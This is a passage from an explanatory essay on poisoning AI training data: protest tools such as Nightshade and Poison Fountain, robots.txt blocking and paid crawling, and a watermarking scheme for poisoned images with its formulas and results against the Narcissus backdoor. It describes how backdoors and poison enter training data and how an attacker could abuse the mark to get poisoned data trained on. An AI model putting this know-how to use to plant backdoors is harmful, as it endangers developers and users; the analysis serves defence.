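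Correctness checks would catch a backdoor only if the poisoned documents were wrong in some way. The gibberish in the 250-document experiment would fail these checks, but insecure code can work exactly as described, and a harmful answer to a user's question can be accurate. To catch insecure code, a developer would need to review its security as well as test whether it works.

### Respecting refusals

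A crawler that obeys robots.txt never enters a tarpit that the file marks as off limits. Respecting refusals would therefore keep much tarpit output out of training data without extra computation. It would also address the complaint that motivated many of the tools, though it wouldn't satisfy the people behind Poison Fountain, who object to machine intelligence itself.

It would also do little about backdoors, because an attacker wants the crawler to visit, and the number of malicious documents would stay the same if other owners withdrew their work. Investigators would, however, have slightly fewer strange pages to rule out.

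About one in six leading websites now blocks AI training crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular websites, 6,368 of which had a readable robots.txt. Of these, 16.8% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot and 17.8% blocked Common Crawl's CCBot, but only 6.7% blocked OpenAI's search crawler. AnswerIndex first published a figure of 25.2% for GPTBot because it had counted 715 sites that denied access to their robots.txt as blocking all crawlers. Under the standard, a crawler may treat such sites as having no restrictions.

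Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, reports a much higher figure in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, nearly 40% of top sites. The gap may come from a different sample or a broader definition of blocking. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17% of Cloudflare customers' sites block AI training and under 1% refuse search. Site owners evidently object to training much more than to automated visits in general.

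Many refusals of AI training are not enforced. According to Cloudflare (2025), more than 3.8 million domains were using its service that adds a no-training request to robots.txt by September 2025, but a crawler can ignore the file. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of bot to 21,491 popular sites. All ten got through on 65.3% of the sites, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*.

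Blocking is especially awkward when a company uses one crawler for both search and training, as Google, Apple and Microsoft do. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* reproduces Cloudflare figures in which training accounts for 51.8% of crawling, mixed uses for 36.6% and search for 8.6%. A small site that blocks a mixed crawler may vanish from search results. Lee and Becker, two Cloudflare employees, call this a "Faustian bargain" in *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post announcing that customers who blocked training would soon block Googlebot too.

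Cloudflare dropped that plan in September. It introduced a setting, described in *Have it both ways* (2026), that blocks training-only crawlers, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but admits the three mixed crawlers with a written request not to train. The site owner has to trust each company to honour the request. Google and Apple do so, according to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026), and Microsoft plans for Bing to read the new rule from early 2027.

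### Paying for access

A licence would give a developer both permission and a named supplier. An artist who sells a picture for training has no reason to send a version altered with Nightshade. If the supplier delivers files directly, an attacker can't use an expired domain to replace them, and the developer knows whom to hold responsible for a backdoor. But a picture library that accepts uploads from thousands of strangers could still pass on an attacker's poisoned images.

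Payment systems for ordinary websites are still new. Cloudflare launched a marketplace for paid crawling in July 2025 and has since changed the model. Under Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), in beta since 30 September, AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare collects and distributes the money. In July, Campbell (2026), in *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*, named only two partners, Ceramic.AI and You.com, neither of which is a leading AI laboratory.

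The payments Campbell describes depend on content appearing in an AI system's answers, so a site whose pages were used only for training might earn nothing. Lohe (2026) describes a more general system in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that would let owners charge for any page or dataset, but it had only a waiting list at the time.

### Watermarks on poisoned data

Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, propose that well-meaning poisoners hide a mark in their data that only authorised people can detect. In their example, a company publishes dashcam pictures that it has altered so that models trained on them fail. A research lab that signs an agreement gets a secret key, uses it to confirm the mark, and then runs the company's software to remove the poison.

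The key is a list of random plus and minus signs, one for each number in the picture. To mark the picture, the company nudges some of those numbers slightly in the direction of their signs. The detector then calculates

score = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + k_d x_d

where x is the picture, k is the key and d is the count of numbers in the picture. In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses mostly cancel out. Every marked position pushes the score up, so a high score reveals the mark. With a wrong key, marked and unmarked pictures look much the same.

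A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and chance typically moves its score by no more than about 55, the square root of 3,072. Marking 1,000 of those numbers by 16 of 255 brightness levels, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, adds about 63 to the score.

The main guarantee, for a separate key per picture, is that a marked picture scores higher than an unmarked one with probability above 1 − 2ω if

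q > (1 ÷ ε) · √(2d · ln(1/ω))

where q is the number of marked positions, ε is the size of each nudge and ω is a small number that the user chooses. For 90% certainty, ω is 0.05 and the CIFAR-10 mark needs about 2,160 positions. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for one key shared by a whole dataset, although it covers most pictures instead of all of them.

They tested two versions. In one, a third party adds the mark on top of the existing poison. In the other, the poisoner reserves some positions for the mark and puts the poison in the rest. The table shows the results for Narcissus, a backdoor attack that succeeded 95.0% of the time without a mark.

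| Marked positions | Third party: AUROC | Third party: attack success | Poisoner: AUROC | Poisoner: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.951 | 93.1% | 0.997 | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 92.4% | 0.999 | 92.0% |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 90.4% | 1.000 | 22.5% |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 90.0% | 1.000 | 9.8% |

Detection worked well with far fewer positions than the guarantee requires. When the poisoner reserved too many positions, little room remained for the poison and the attack failed. The same trade-off appeared with poison that ruins a model's general accuracy, on larger image datasets and in a text backdoor. Marking finished poison took about 30 seconds for all of CIFAR-10, and checking it took about 40.

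Diffusion purification made detection of the mark little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54. It also cut the success rate of the two backdoors to 17% or less, so Zhu and colleagues argue that losing the mark no longer matters. They name Glaze and Nightshade as examples of poisoning for good purposes but did not test the scheme on either.

### Would protesters use the mark, and could attackers fake it?

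The scheme suits an organisation with a list of approved users, such as an art platform that licenses some of its pictures. An individual artist with one paying customer can send the original file instead. Artists who mainly want to keep their work out of training might share a key with AI companies so the companies could discard it, but people who want to damage the model, such as Poison Fountain's developer, have no reason to do so.

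Many separate keys would also cause false alarms. If 10,000 artists each had a key, and each key wrongly matched one clean picture in 10,000, a clean picture would have about a 63% chance of matching at least one key. Artists would need a shared registry, and somebody would have to run it and protect the keys.

An attacker could also use the scheme, since Zhu and colleagues demonstrated it on working backdoors. If developers delete all marked data, an attacker who marks poisoned data only gets it deleted. The scheme becomes dangerous if developers take the mark as a sign of good intentions, run the supposed owner's cleaning software, and then train on the data. The mark also doesn't help developers find attackers who leave their poisoned files unmarked.

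To prevent forgery, Zhu and colleagues suggest adding a tag computed from each file with a second secret key. Someone who stole only the first key could not pass off other pictures as the owner's. But the tag depends on the exact file, so it would stop matching if a website compressed the picture.

### Leverage and collateral damage

Supporters of protest poisoning say it gives creators some power when companies ignore their refusals. The scraping of Cara and the disguised crawlers on Gergely Nagy's server show that this happens, but some large companies, including Google and Apple, do honour refusals.

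The evidence that poisoning makes licensing more attractive is much weaker. The argument is sound in principle, but cleaning cloaked pictures would probably cost a large company much less than licensing them. The Nightshade team argues for this effect but did not measure it. Lee and Becker want creators to be paid, but they rely on blocking crawlers and never mention poisoning. Cloudflare's payment systems are better evidence that refusal gives creators some leverage, though the early partners were small companies.

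Critics worry that poisoning could harm people who never took anybody's work. TechRadar calls it both an act of protest and a genuine security concern. Users could be harmed if a chatbot opens a poisoned page and repeats its errors, or if they run code that a model learned from Poison Fountain. Research on these tools has not documented any actual harm.

Direct evidence shows that public datasets such as Common Crawl and FineWeb are contaminated, but not that this has caused damage. Blocking also affects public archives, because slightly more leading sites block Common Crawl's CCBot than OpenAI's GPTBot. OpenAI can replace some of the missing pages with licensed ones, but a university group that relies on Common Crawl probably can't.

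The claim about small developers is plausible because defences have fixed costs. If a detection system cost $500,000 to build, it would add 0.05% to a $1 billion training budget and 50% to a $1 million one. Small developers are also more likely to rely on public filters, which let through nearly all of Poison Fountain's code. But small developers also include people who fine-tune a model to copy one illustrator, and Glaze is meant to stop them.

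The tools' opponents on Reddit mostly didn't object on moral grounds. Zhang and colleagues found 14 posts in pro-AI communities that criticised cloaking, poisoning or tarpits. Six questioned whether the tools worked, two accepted that artists were free to use them, and none opposed their use in principle. Doubts were also common in anti-AI communities, where 46.1% of threads announcing a new tool contained some scepticism.

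The argument that these tools give creators leverage is strongest when a company can avoid the tool by leaving the work alone or paying for it. Glaze and a tarpit on pages that robots.txt disallows both meet that condition. Poison Fountain doesn't, because its makers would still target a company that licensed its training data.
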